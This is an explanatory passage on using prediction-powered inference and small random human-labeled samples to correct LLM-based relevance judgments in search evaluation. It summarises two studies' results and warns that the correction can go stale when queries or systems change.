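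A random sample labeled by people can also correct a search system's score without anyone finding the individual errors. Suppose an LLM's labels give a system an average precision of 0.60 over 3,000 queries. People also label 30 of those queries, chosen at random. On these 30, the LLM's labels give 0.62 and the human labels give 0.50. The LLM-based score is 0.12 too high on the sample, so the corrected estimate for all the queries is 0.60 − 0.12 = 0.48. This is the basic form of prediction-powered inference. The estimate stays unbiased even if the LLM is a bad judge, but it is then less precise.

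*Reliable Confidence Intervals for Information Retrieval Evaluation Using Generative A.I.* (Oosterhuis, Jagerman and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to search and compared it with a second one, which replaces each LLM label with an optimistic and a pessimistic version. Human labels determine how far apart the two versions must be for the range between them to contain the true score 95% of the time. Both methods gave reliable intervals with about 30 human-labeled queries. The second can also give an interval for each query, which could show where the LLM needs help from people.

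*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) tests such a correction on a public dataset of shopping searches. With 30 human-labeled examples, adding labels from Claude 3 Sonnet cut the standard error of precision in the top four results from 4.45 to 3.50. Matching that with human labels alone would have taken about 48 examples. In a live search system, estimates from 100 human labels and 8,400 LLM judgments correctly predicted how three versions would rank in a later test on customers. The uncorrected LLM scores couldn't separate the versions. This result is encouraging, but a random guess would get the order right one time in six.

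The human sample has to come from the same kinds of queries as the rest of the data. If people start searching for different things, or a new search system returns different kinds of near misses, last year's correction may no longer be accurate.
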